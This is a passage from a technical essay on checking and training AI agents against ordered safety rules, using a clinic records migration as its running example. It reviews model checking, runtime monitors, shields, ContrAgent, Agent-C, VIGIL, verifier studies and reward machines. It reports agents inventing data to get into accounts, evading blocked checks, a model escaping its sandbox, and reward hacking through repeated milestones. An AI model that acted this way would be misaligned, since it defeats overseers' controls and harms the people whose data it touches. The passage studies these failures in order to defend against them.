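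The tree is also limited to the branches that appeared in the sampled runs. If an agent breaks a rule in 10% of its runs, there is a 59% chance that five independent runs will contain no violation. Zhan and colleagues sampled because a complete search is often infeasible in realistic simulators. They caution that a safe result in simulation doesn't guarantee safety in a real kitchen.

### Plans that are too long to search

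Dantas and colleagues report that existing verified systems handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions. Software engineering can take more than 100 actions and autonomous research more than 500, and none of the studies they reviewed applies model checking at that scale. They say this is because the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the plan and because a language model can choose among about 100,000 tokens at each step.

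Tracking many independent facts makes a plan harder to check than length alone does. A fixed sequence of 500 actions has only 501 states, while 30 facts that can each be true or false give more than a billion combinations. A checker also doesn't have to treat every token as a separate choice, since the clinic needs only six kinds of action. Some of the systems behind the 5-to-30 range check actions during a run, and another looks at a plan through a window of five actions, so the range is better read as a record of what people have tried than as a limit.

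A checker can reduce the search by verifying only the critical segments of a plan, such as a chain of deletions, and treating the rest as harmless. But it can be hard to tell which steps are harmless. When the clinic's agent cleared its disk on the third day, the step looked like routine tidying, but it destroyed the backup. The checker can guard against such surprises by assuming nothing about what happened before a critical segment. At the clinic, it would check the segment from approval to deletion starting in the automaton's Unverified state, so the segment would pass only if it included its own verification.

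Another proposal, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, starts with a coarse model and adds detail where a search shows it matters. Suppose the clinic's coarse model leaves out the lock on the old database. The checker finds a run in which the agent compares the databases, a laboratory result arrives, and the agent deletes it along with the old records. This run can't happen in practice, because the locked database would have rejected the result. The clinic adds the lock to the model and searches again. It never has to add facts that don't affect the rule, such as the order in which the agent copied the patients' records.

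This works only if the coarse model allows everything that can really happen, though it may also allow some things that can't. A clean result then applies to the real system as well. Suppose that in the model, records disappear only when the agent deletes them, but the real database has a setting that makes them expire. The model is then wrong because it rules out something that can happen, and searching it more thoroughly won't reveal the mistake.

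Dantas and colleagues also suggest verifying a plan template once and then checking that each new plan follows it. A company that migrates records for many clinics could reuse one template. If an agent plans as it goes, the checks have to happen during the run.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose the same kind of check for powerful AI systems in general. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof others can check, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct. In the clinic example, the table of states is the world model, the two rules are the specification, and the search is the verifier. For a more complicated system, the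 proof might only show that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

The specification is the hardest part to imagine at this scale, because nobody can write down everything that people value. Dalrymple suggested in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) that this might not be necessary. His "deontic sufficiency hypothesis" is that there is a set of human-understandable features of finite trajectories that can feasibly be kept within limits, and that doing so would make an existential catastrophe improbable. "Deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions; the specification would list what an AI system must not do to the world, without describing the best possible future.

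For the clinic, such features might be the number of missing records, the number of hours credentials stay live, and the number of records outside its systems. Considering only finite trajectories makes checking easier, but harm that appears after the trajectory ends counts only if some feature indicates it earlier. Whether a list of features is sufficient depends on how the world works, so a proof about the list can't settle the question.

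Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, while the dangers are physical. To prove that an AI system's actions won't harm people, one would need an accurate model of human bodies and their surroundings, and detailed measurements of their current state. Dickson expects the best achievable guarantees to cover rough approximations of the world over short periods.

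Supporters of the approach reply that a world model can leave many outcomes open and the proof can cover all of them, just as the clinic's model allows for the laboratory machine either sending results or not. Software can also compare the model's predictions with what happens, and switch to a simple backup system when they differ. These measures work well for uncertainty that the modellers know about, but less well for something they never considered, particularly if the harm is complete before anyone notices a difference.

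Suppose the clinic proves that, according to its world model, the chance of losing a record is at most one in a million. If there is also a 1% chance that the model omits something important, the clinic can only conclude that the overall chance is at most about 1%. It could lower that bound by improving the model, but hardly at all by strengthening the proof. An incomplete specification causes the same problem, since a proof about deletions wouldn't cover the expiry setting.

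The objections are therefore stronger in some settings than in others. The state of a database is already symbolic, and the clinic can inspect all of it, so a world model of the migration could be nearly exact, but nobody has a comparable model of how doctors will react to a missing laboratory result.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up the proposal in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which it launched in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. The original plan was to use advanced AI to help people build world models and proofs. A "gatekeeper" built from these would check the decisions of AI systems in confined areas, such as balancing an electricity grid. Engineers already have good mathematical models of electricity grids, so success there would be stronger evidence that the verifier works than that the wider world can be modelled.

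## Checking actions while the agent runs

The clinic's agent reacts to whatever its tools return over the five days instead of following a finished plan, so a program has to check each action just before it takes effect. The program can use the trace so far and the proposed action, but it has no information about what the agent will do next.

### What a monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studied monitors that watch a program and can intervene only by stopping it. It showed that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. When a monitor stops a run, it has observed only the steps so far, so it must also stop every other run that begins with those steps. The monitor therefore enforces a property that is defined by which beginnings are forbidden, and any such property is a safety property.

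For example, the clinic wants the agent to revoke every credential eventually. On the fourth day, both credentials still work. If the monitor stops the agent now, it may prevent a revocation planned for the fifth day. If it lets the agent continue, the agent may never revoke anything. A deadline lets the monitor detect the failure, but stopping the agent at the deadline would still leave the credentials working.

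Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker (2005) studied more powerful monitors, called edit automata, which can hold back actions and insert others. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the example of a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton can hold each payment until the agent sends the confirmation, then release the payment followed by the confirmation, so no payment goes through without one.

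Holding an action back works only if the agent can carry on without its result. The clinic can't withhold a credential until the agent revokes it, because the agent needs the credential to do its job. Inserting an action works better here, with the clinic's software revoking any credentials that are still live when the agent stops.

Most software for supervising agents has to decide on each action as the agent proposes it. Ray proves that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, even if it may replace a proposed action with a different one. For example, if a rule requires the agent to confirm each payment after making it, the monitor can't recall an unconfirmed payment once the money has gone, and refusing the payment may obstruct an agent that was about to confirm. The proof requires the monitor to leave compliant runs unchanged. Without that condition, a monitor could enforce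 any prohibition by blocking everything.

The proof also assumes that the monitor can answer every question in its rules correctly. A program can reliably add up the day's transfers to one recipient, but deciding whether an email contains personal data requires a judge that sometimes makes mistakes. A stricter judge misses fewer violations but blocks more harmless actions. Ray points out that the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, sets the best possible trade-off between these two errors for a given kind of information, so improving on it requires more information.

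Even a good judge can repeatedly block harmless actions during a long run. A judge that catches 95% of violations and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions will block about ten harmless actions in a run of 1,000 actions with a single violation.

### Shielding

Some actions break no rule themselves but make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose the clinic's rules require every credential to be revoked by midnight, and deleting the old records takes three hours. As on the Friday evening described earlier, the agent can't revoke a credential while a job is using it, and the manager isn't there to cancel the job. If the agent starts deleting at 10 p.m., it breaks no rule yet, but the job will keep the credential live until 1 a.m. A monitor that blocks only rule-breaking actions will let the job start, and it can't prevent the violation at midnight because there is no new action to block.

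In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues proposed a shield, which blocks any action that could make a violation unavoidable. To build one, people need a model of how the surroundings can respond to each action. A program then works backwards from the states to avoid:

- B₀ is the set of states in which a rule is broken.
- Bₖ₊₁ contains all of Bₖ, plus every state in which each available action has at least one possible result in Bₖ.

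The program repeats the second step until it adds nothing new. The shield then allows an action only if all of its possible results are outside the final set. If the clinic's agent acts once an hour, the program finds these states:

| Round | States added |
|---|---|
| 0 | Midnight, with a live credential |
| 1 | 11 p.m., with at least one hour of the job left |
| 2 | 10 p.m., with at least two hours of the job left |
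| 3 | 9 p.m., with all three hours of the job left |

A fourth round would add 8 p.m. with four hours left, but the job never takes that long. The shield therefore lets the agent start at 8 p.m. and blocks a start at 9 p.m. or later. The shield always leaves the agent a permitted action, because a state where every action is dangerous would itself be in the set. At 9 p.m., for example, the agent can revoke its credentials and get new ones in the morning.

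A shield of this kind blocks any action that could lead to a violation, even if a violation is unlikely. If the job could take four hours on a busy night, the shield would also block an 8 p.m. start, although the job would usually finish in time. Later work on probabilistic shields accounts for how likely each result is.

The shield also depends on its model. If the model omits the fact that the access system won't revoke credentials in use, the shield will treat the 10 p.m. start as harmless. Ray's proof avoids the problem by assuming that blocking an action has no effect on the world. That assumption is reasonable for a rule such as "never email patient data", but less so for a deadline, which can pass while the agent is blocked.

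### How current systems decide

In ContrAgent, the contract-based system by Xiao and colleagues, a language model drafts the contracts from a policy document, and people review them after they are translated back into English. During the run, the monitor tracks what remains of each condition. For example, once the agent has verified the backup, nothing remains of "no delete until verify". If what remains of a condition cannot be satisfied, the monitor blocks the action. It can also suggest a safe alternative or refer the decision to a person. The agent receives a message giving the contract's name, the reason and, where possible, what to do first.

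*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Agent-C, which intervenes while the model is still writing its tool call. Developers write rules with operators such as *Before*. In the simplest case, Before(*delete*, *verify*) expresses the clinic's precedence rule.

When the model has written a complete call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses the logic solver Z3 to check whether any continuation could satisfy all the rules. If Z3 doesn't find one, Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again. Agent-C can go back to an earlier point in the text if the model's word-by-word probabilities are available, but it has to prompt closed models again from the start.

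A rule that uses only *Before* would accept a stale backup. But Agent-C's rules can also check a tool's state, so the clinic could supply a function that returns whether the verified backup still matches the database.

Both systems consider how a run could continue, but Xiao and colleagues' ContrAgent checks each contract separately, while Agent-C considers the rules together. Suppose one rule requires a report to the manager after every deletion, and another forbids any message after the agent revokes its credentials. If the agent deletes records and then proposes to revoke its credentials before reporting, it can still satisfy either rule by itself, but not both. ContrAgent would allow the revocation, and Agent-C would reject it. Neither system would stop the 10 p.m. deletion without an extra rule, because under their logic the agent could still revoke the credential at 11.

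Agents can install skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools. The documents that come with them contain rules such as "validate an intermediate result before using it", but nothing enforces these rules. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) converts them into logical conditions and uses those to check each proposed call against the run so far, keeping track of which object each step refers to. In one recorded run on dashcam video, an agent estimated the camera's motion and used the estimate to mark moving objects without checking it first. The agent later validated the final output, but that didn't make up for the missing check. At the clinic, this kind of tracking would prevent a successful test of Tuesday's backup from counting as a test of Wednesday's.

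On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL caught 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. In 216 runs of skills from NVIDIA and other suppliers, it found 34 confirmed violations, including a fault in NVIDIA's specifications that the company acknowledged. VIGIL depends on a complete log of tool calls, so it won't detect deletions made inside a script that the agent runs.

AgentSpec, by Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun, uses simpler rules, each with a triggering event, a condition on the current situation and a response. ProbGuard, from the same group, learns a model of the agent's behaviour and intervenes when the estimated risk of a future violation passes a threshold. This could give a warning before the agent reaches a dead end, but a clinic that migrates its records once has few runs to learn from. Safety Chip (2024) applies temporal logic to robots and removes unsafe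 actions from their options.

| System | What it uses | When it intervenes | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContrAgent | Contracts on tool calls and results | No continuation could satisfy one of the contracts | Blocks, redirects or asks a person |
| Agent-C | Ordering rules and the state of the tools | It finds no continuation that satisfies all the rules | Has the model write another call |
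| VIGIL | Skill documents and the operator's own rules | The proposed call breaks a rule, given the run so far | Blocks and identifies the faulty step |
| AgentSpec | Rules triggered by events | A rule's condition is true | Carries out the rule's response |
| ProbGuard | A learned model of the agent | The estimated risk is too high | Intervenes before the violation |
| Safety Chip | Temporal logic for robots | An action is unsafe under the rules | Removes the action from the options |

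### How ContrAgent performed

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on live tasks from SOPBench, which covers seven kinds of customer service, including a bank, a hotel and a university. The policy permits some tasks and forbids others. A good safeguard should let the agent complete the first kind and stop it from completing the second. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 40 tasks of each kind of service:

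| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Policy in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The judge stopped forbidden tasks as reliably as ContrAgent did, but it also prevented most permitted ones. It did worst with complicated policies. On tasks with ten or more constraints, agents with the judge completed only 6% of permitted tasks, while those with ContrAgent completed all of them. With a weaker model, putting the policy in the prompt stopped only 45% of forbidden tasks. ContrAgent still stopped 98%, although the weaker agent completed only 68% of permitted tasks.

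The same contracts caught only 75% of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from 23 models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the live test, they caught 55% of 95 unsafe runs. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to violations that no contract covered. The 98% is therefore not an estimate of the share of all violations that ContrAgent would catch. For 19 of the 23 models, the contracts raised false alarms on under 1% of safe runs.

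The AgentDojo benchmark tests resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. ContrAgent flagged any recipient or other target that first appeared in a tool's output, and blocked actions on it unless the task required it. This reduced the success rate of attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% across 22 models. However, ContrAgent decided which targets a task required by using the benchmark's reference solutions, which an ordinary user couldn't supply. Another version reduced the rate to 1.7%, but Xiao and colleagues had derived its contracts from the same attacks used to test it.

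These AgentDojo results come from replaying recordings. Once ContrAgent blocked an action, the replay counted the attack as defeated, though a live agent might have tried something else. Ray proves that, in general, you can't determine how an agent would behave with a monitor from recordings of it without one.

ContrAgent can also grade finished runs. On R-Judge, a set of 571 records, it identified unsafe behaviour with an F1 score of 91.8%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o and about 89% for people. On τ²-bench, Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain. Every one of those tasks had a violation in at least one attempt, mainly because Claude broke the rule against sending text and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks completed in all four attempts without a violation was 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains.

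Two of ContrAgent's three authors work at Sponsio Labs, which makes the open-source software that ContrAgent grew out of. The live SOPBench figures deserve the most weight because they reflect how the agent reacts to being blocked.

### What Agent-C's 100% covers

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench's 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. It achieved "100 percent conformance" with every model they tried. These are results for the shop tasks. DynaGuard, one of the alternatives, uses a language model to judge whether each call follows a policy written in English:

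| Model and safeguard | Followed the policy | Followed it and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, none | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5, none | 91.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | 93.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% |

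Agent-C made the agents more useful as well as more compliant. The gain was large for Qwen3-32B and small for the stronger models. On the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C, at 38.7% against 35.8%. Kamath and colleagues wrote the rules for AgentSpec, and AgentSpec's own developers might have got better results. With Qwen3-32B, tasks took an average of 480 seconds under Agent-C, compared with 333 seconds without a safeguard.

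The 100% means the agent's tool calls followed the rules Kamath and colleagues had encoded. Agents could still fail their tasks, and even Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed about a fifth of the shop tasks. The figure doesn't cover rules that nobody encoded, or anything false or confidential that an agent writes to a customer without calling a tool.

The theorem behind the figure also assumes that no other process changes the state of the tools. At the clinic, this assumption would fail if reception registered a patient between Agent-C's check and the deletion. The theorem does not cover runs that end in an error. If an agent stops before taking a required action, such as revoking a credential, Agent-C labels the run as ending in an error, but the credential still works.

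Approval is another weak point because the agent itself records a customer's consent, by calling *action_confirmed*, a tool that does nothing else. Requiring this call before a refund protects the customer only if something ensures that the customer agreed. The clinic would do better to have the manager's own system record the approval.

Kamath and colleagues also wrote 34 tasks in which a user tries to get the agent to break the policy. Without a safeguard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of the shop tasks. With Agent-C, no model did so in any task. This is encouraging, but if the 34 tasks were a random sample of such attempts, the result would still be compatible with up to about 8% of attempts succeeding.

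### The verifier tax

Blocking unsafe actions is of limited use if the agent then fails the task or completes it unsafely in another way. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, studied this on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. They used two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and compared three designs:

- **No verifier:** the model's tool calls take effect immediately.
- **General verifier:** the model first makes a plan, then proposes an action, and then checks that action in a separate step.
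- **Policy verifier:** the same, except that the checking step also receives the shop's or airline's rules.

In each run, one model did all the jobs. If the verifier rejected an action, it gave a reason and the agent could revise the action. After three rejections in a row, the software let the last proposal through. Sah and colleagues ran every task three times with each model and design, 2,970 runs in total. A success counted as safe only if the agent had verified the customer's identity where required, obtained explicit confirmation for irreversible changes, and made up no data.

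The first figure in each cell is the share of tasks completed, and the second is the share completed safely:

| Model and tasks | No verifier | General verifier | Policy verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% / 0.0% | 20.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
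| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

The verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions (with GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks), but safe success was below 5% in all but one setting. Safe success was just as rare without a verifier, at 0% to 2.6%, so blocking does not appear to be the cause. With GLM-4-9B, the verifiers raised safe success slightly.

Sah and colleagues call the extra computation the verifier tax. The designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the simplest design, which had neither a verifier nor a planning step. Some of the increase comes from planning, so the verifier alone probably adds less.

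The verifier intercepted 94% of the agent's bad proposals, yet the agent still committed a violation in nearly every successful run. Part of the reason may be that the verifier and the final audit applied different rules. The most common violation was inventing data, which occurred in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's shop runs. In one run without a verifier, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and got into an account. A policy verifier that followed its instructions would have allowed this search, because they require it to approve every search for a customer's ID.

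Sah and colleagues instead argue that the verifier recognises unsafe actions well enough, but the agent can't find a safe alternative. They report that agents failed to find one after nearly 85% of interventions. But these agents failed most tasks even without a rejection or tool error. Such runs succeeded 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for runs with a rejection but no tool errors. Only runs with both did much worse, at 7.7%. The finding that GPT-OSS-20B never recovered from a safety rejection in the shop is based on only three rejections.

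Dantas and colleagues offer a third explanation, which is that a blocked agent gets around the check by finding another way to reach the same goal. OpenAI's model did this when it spent an hour escaping its sandbox. The τ-bench results don't show that agents did this, since they invented data even without a verifier.

Dantas and colleagues describe the verifier tax as a single study's finding. The closest comparable results point the other way. On the same benchmark, Agent-C more than doubled the share of shop tasks that Qwen3-32B completed within the rules. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also reports that blocking increased task success, in this case with short Python checks on a tool's arguments and the database. The blocked actions would have left the database in a state from which the agent couldn't complete the task. These studies used different models and definitions of a violation,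 so they aren't replications, but they make it unlikely that blocking generally leaves fewer than 5% of tasks safely completed.

### What should happen after a block

An agent is more likely to recover if the monitor tells it what is missing. If the monitor blocks the deletion of old records without giving a reason, the agent can't tell whether the backup is stale, the manager hasn't approved or the clinic never permits deletion. A message such as "Verify the backup again, because you have written data since the last check" tells the agent what to do next. The agent may still not act on it. On SOPBench's healthcare tasks, ContrAgent reduced the completion of permitted tasks from 90% to 83% because the agent didn't try again after a block, although it was free to.

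How the agent retries also affects how many tasks it completes and how many tokens it uses. Kamath and colleagues compared two versions of Agent-C with Qwen3-8B. One went back to an earlier point in the unfinished call, and the other prompted the model again from the start. Both followed the policy in every run, but the first completed more shop tasks (42.1% versus 36.5%) and used fewer tokens.

Allowing more attempts helps less. In a separate experiment, Sah and colleagues raised the limit on a GPT-OSS-20B conversation from 15 turns to 30, and success on the shop tasks rose from 3.2% to 5.2%. Raising the limit to 80 turns brought no further improvement. In the 28 runs where the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, it gave the same reason each time. The software then let the last proposal through, and only one of those runs succeeded.

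Sah and colleagues propose catching invented data by checking that every identifier in a tool call appeared in an earlier tool result, but they haven't tested this. A program could do the check without a language model's judgement, though it should also accept identifiers that the customer supplied. At the clinic, the check would stop the agent from citing an approval number that the manager's system never issued.

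If the agent still can't find a permitted way to do the task, it needs a safe fallback. In one of Sah and colleagues' airline runs, a customer demanded a refund that the rules didn't allow. The verifier blocked the refund, and the agent explained the rule. When the customer insisted, the agent passed the case to a person, which the benchmark counted as a success. Letting the last proposal through after three rejections is useful in an experiment that measures failures, but at the clinic it could delete the only good copy of the records.

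Detailed feedback can also help an agent that is looking for a way around a rule. The clinic could therefore limit the number of blocked attempts at the same goal. For example, after three blocked attempts to remove old records by any command, the software would suspend the agent's access to the database and call the manager. Before suspending access, the software should confirm that doing so is safe at that stage, using the same backward search that a shield uses.

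## Training agents on staged objectives

A monitor can only stop the clinic's agent from deleting records too early, while reinforcement learning can make the agent less likely to try. Developers have the agent attempt the migration many times on copies of the clinic's databases, score what it does, and adjust it towards whatever scored well. The agent learns only what the scores reward, so the scores have to include the clinic's rules, but rules about order are awkward to turn into scores.

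### Why the current state isn't enough

Most reinforcement learning assumes a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Suppose the clinic awards 10 points for deleting the old records, which ends the run, and deducts 1 point for verifying the backup, because that takes time. Once the agent has verified the backup and cleared the test machine, the databases and the backup look exactly as they did before. A Markov reward for deletion must therefore be the same whether or not the agent verified first, so the agent scores 10 if it deletes at once and 9 if it verifies first.

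Changing the value of a deletion doesn't help. If a deletion is worth r points, the agent scores r by deleting at once and r − 1 by verifying first, so verifying first is never the best choice. The clinic could instead give the agent 2 points for each verification, but then it can keep collecting points by verifying until the run ends.

David Abel and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. Suppose a clinic accepts dates in either of two formats, as long as the agent uses the same one in the morning and evening batches, and the state doesn't record the morning's choice. If both consistent policies earn the highest possible score, then either format is optimal in each batch, and no Markov reward can prevent a policy that mixes the formats from earning the highest score too.

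### Reward machines

The remedy is to add the missing history to the state. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe a method they first proposed in 2018. A reward machine is a finite automaton that also determines the reward at each step. The automaton for the clinic's precedence and freshness rules becomes a reward machine once each transition has a number:

| Machine state | *write* | *verify* | *delete* |
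|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified (start) | 0, stays in Unverified | −1, moves to Verified | −100, ends the run |
| Verified | 0, moves to Unverified | −1, stays in Verified | +10, ends the run |

The trace *verify, delete* now scores 9, and *delete* alone scores −100. *Verify, write, delete* scores −101 because the write makes the backup stale, but verifying again before the deletion raises the score to 8. Doing nothing scores 0, so the agent has a reason both to finish and to follow the rules.

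The agent must also observe the machine's state. Otherwise its situation looks the same before and after it verifies, although it should *verify* the first time and *delete* the second. An agent limited to choosing between these two actions at random would do best by verifying about 90% of the time, and would still average about −10 points. Once the agent observes both the databases and the machine's state, the reward is Markov again, and ordinary learning methods apply. For a language model, the software could add a line such as "backup not verified since last write" to each tool result.

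Because the machine's rules are known, the agent can learn about several of the machine's states from one experience. If the agent deletes the practice records without verifying, a program can calculate the reward for the same deletion in the Verified state and train the agent on both results. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that this method still leads to an optimal policy in the limit, provided the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

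They also tried training a separate policy for each move between machine states. This method can learn quickly but may settle on a worse solution. In their example, an agent has to fetch coffee and take it to an office. The policy for fetching coffee goes to the nearest coffee machine, even if using a more distant one would make the whole trip shorter. At the clinic, a policy trained only to finish copying might choose the fastest method even if its output takes an extra day to compare.

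A reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it can't count arbitrarily high. It can check that an agent with two credentials has revoked both, but if the number of credentials has no limit, it can't check that as many were revoked as were issued. It also depends on a program that detects events, and the agent may learn to fool that program by writing "backup verified" without verifying the backup.

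The size of the penalty also matters. In the coffee example, breaking a decoration ends the run with a reward of zero, so an agent that cannot deliver the coffee loses nothing by breaking one. This is why the clinic's machine deducts 100 points.

### What finite practice can guarantee

A correct reward doesn't ensure that the agent will learn the right behaviour from a limited number of attempts. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) asked which temporal-logic objectives allow a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. Under this guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent learns a policy whose chance of satisfying the objective is within ε of the best possible. The number of practice steps may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown probabilities in the environment.

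They proved that a formula has such a guarantee only if some fixed number of steps, known in advance, is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies it. Neither "the agent eventually revokes the credential" nor "the clinic never loses the backup" meets this condition. Rajeev Alur and colleagues published a weaker version of the theorem at about the same time.

The reason is that a very small probability can decide the outcome of an endless run. Suppose the clinic will keep its backup forever on one of two disks. One disk is sound, and the other has a probability p of destroying the backup on any night. Choosing the faulty disk makes an eventual loss certain, however small p is. But the agent can tell the disks apart only by seeing a failure, and N nights of practice reveal one with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. To choose correctly with probability 1 − δ, whichever disk is faulty,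 it needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.05, that is about 230 nights if p is 1 in 100, and 2.3 million if p is 1 in a million. Since the agent doesn't know p, no number of nights is certain to be enough. Yang and colleagues tested existing learning algorithms on a similar two-choice problem and found that the algorithms needed more practice as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

A time limit removes the difficulty. If the backup only has to survive five nights and p is 1 in a million, choosing the wrong disk adds a risk of at most 5 in a million, so the agent can be nearly optimal without knowing which disk is faulty. The clinic can therefore make the theorem's favourable case apply to all its rules by fixing a maximum number of actions for the run. A guarantee that the run will end at some unknown time isn't enough.

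Yang and colleagues list other workarounds. Developers can give the algorithm a lower limit on the environment's nonzero probabilities, or accept whatever accuracy it achieves in the time available, which may come with no guarantee. They can also change the objective so that later events count for less, but for a safety rule this has the same drawback as discounting a cost limit.

Even in the favourable case, training guarantees only that the agent will behave near-optimally in an environment like the one it trained in. If every policy in that environment has a 10% chance of losing a record, an optimal agent will lose a record in 10% of runs.

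### Learning goals and limits separately

A reward machine combines progress and safety in one score. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (ACQL; Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) presents a method for robots that separates them. The method first converts a temporal-logic formula into an automaton. For each automaton state, a program then finds the transitions that would make success impossible and negates their conditions to form the safety condition for that stage. The remaining transitions out of the state supply the stage's subgoals.

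The agent then learns to predict, for each action, the future reward and the smallest safety margin during the rest of the run. The margin is negative if the agent breaks a condition. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward among those with a positive predicted margin. To learn from failures, it uses hindsight experience replay, which treats a place the agent reached by mistake as if it had been the goal.

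Manganaris and colleagues compared ACQL with a reward machine and with the Logical Options Framework, which trains a separate policy for each subgoal. These are the success rates for a simulated four-legged robot:

| Task | ACQL | Logical options | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals in order | 98.8% | 91.2% | 1.2% |
| Two goals in any order | 98.8% | 76.2% | 2.5% |
| One goal, with a forbidden area | 85.0% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
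| Two goals, with an area forbidden until the first | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Endless loop between two goals, with a forbidden area | 77.5% | 0% | 0% |

The fourth task is the closest to "no delete until verify", because its restriction ends when the agent reaches a milestone. ACQL did much better than the alternatives on this task, but it was not reliable. With a simpler robot, its average success rate on the same task was 60%, with a standard deviation of 54.8 points over five training runs. Given those figures, three runs must have produced an agent that always succeeded and two an agent that never did.

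Removing hindsight replay from ACQL reduced average success on all tasks except the loop from 91.5% to 12.9%. On the tasks with safety conditions, having ACQL predict the total of future safety costs instead of the smallest safety margin reduced average success from 75.4% to 4.6%. ACQL also trained a policy that reached three goals in a storage cabinet without touching the walls or table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated trials, and the researchers then ran it on a real robot arm in a cabinet with exactly the same shape as the simulated one.

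ACQL's safety limit applies to an average, as in a constrained decision process, so a policy can meet the limit despite a rare violation if many other runs are safe. The proof that ACQL converges to the best policy assumes unlimited training and a finite environment, which is consistent with Yang and colleagues' theorem.

Learning the parts of an objective separately can also be misleading. Suppose the agent can finish by Friday or keep every record safe, but not both. In *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control* (2026), Sharpless, So and colleagues show that the best achievable score on the combined task can be lower than the best score on either part, and derive rules for splitting a temporal-logic task without this error. Under these rules, each part's target includes being able to complete the remaining parts, so the agent should reach a goal only in a way that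 leaves the others achievable.

The method learned to visit up to 128 targets in a fixed order. If the targets can be visited in any order, the number of separate estimates needed grows exponentially, reaching 1,023 for ten targets. Fixing the order of stages therefore makes the clinic's objective easier to learn as well as easier to check. The equations are exact only if each action has a predictable result.

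People can also use examples to build the stages into training. Jayaraman's *Specification-Guided Safety for Vision-Based Robot Learners* describes landmark graphs, which Watson and colleagues published in 2025. A teacher draws a graph of intermediate situations, such as "holding block A", and shows the robot pictures of each. The robot chooses a path, learns to move from one situation to the next, and queries the teacher to check whether it succeeded. It stacked blocks in 95% of attempts. Unlike landmarks in planning, these situations can lie on alternative paths, so the robot may skip some of them. Adding safety constraints to the graphs was still future work.

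### When milestones become the goal

Long tasks give an agent little to learn from if it is rewarded only at the end, so developers add rewards for intermediate steps, such as the bonus for verifying. Suppose each verification carries a 1-point penalty and a 2-point bonus, a deletion earns 10 points, and each step counts for 0.99 times as much as the one before. Verifying once and then deleting scores 10.9. Verifying forever scores 100, so the highest-scoring policy never finishes the migration.

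Giving the bonus only when the backup was previously unverified doesn't solve this. The agent can write something pointless to make the backup stale, verify it, and repeat, for a score of about 50. In their 1999 paper on reward shaping, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell cite a similar case in which a simulated cyclist, rewarded for riding towards a goal, learned to ride in circles.

Their solution, potential-based shaping, gives every state s a potential Φ(s) and replaces the reward r with

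r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. The agent gains points when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses them when it moves back. Over a whole run the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving only terms for the first and last states. Ng and colleagues proved that adding these points never changes which policies are optimal.

For the clinic's reward machine, let Φ be 5 in the Verified state and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 0.99. The extra points are then:

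| Move | Extra points |
|---|---|
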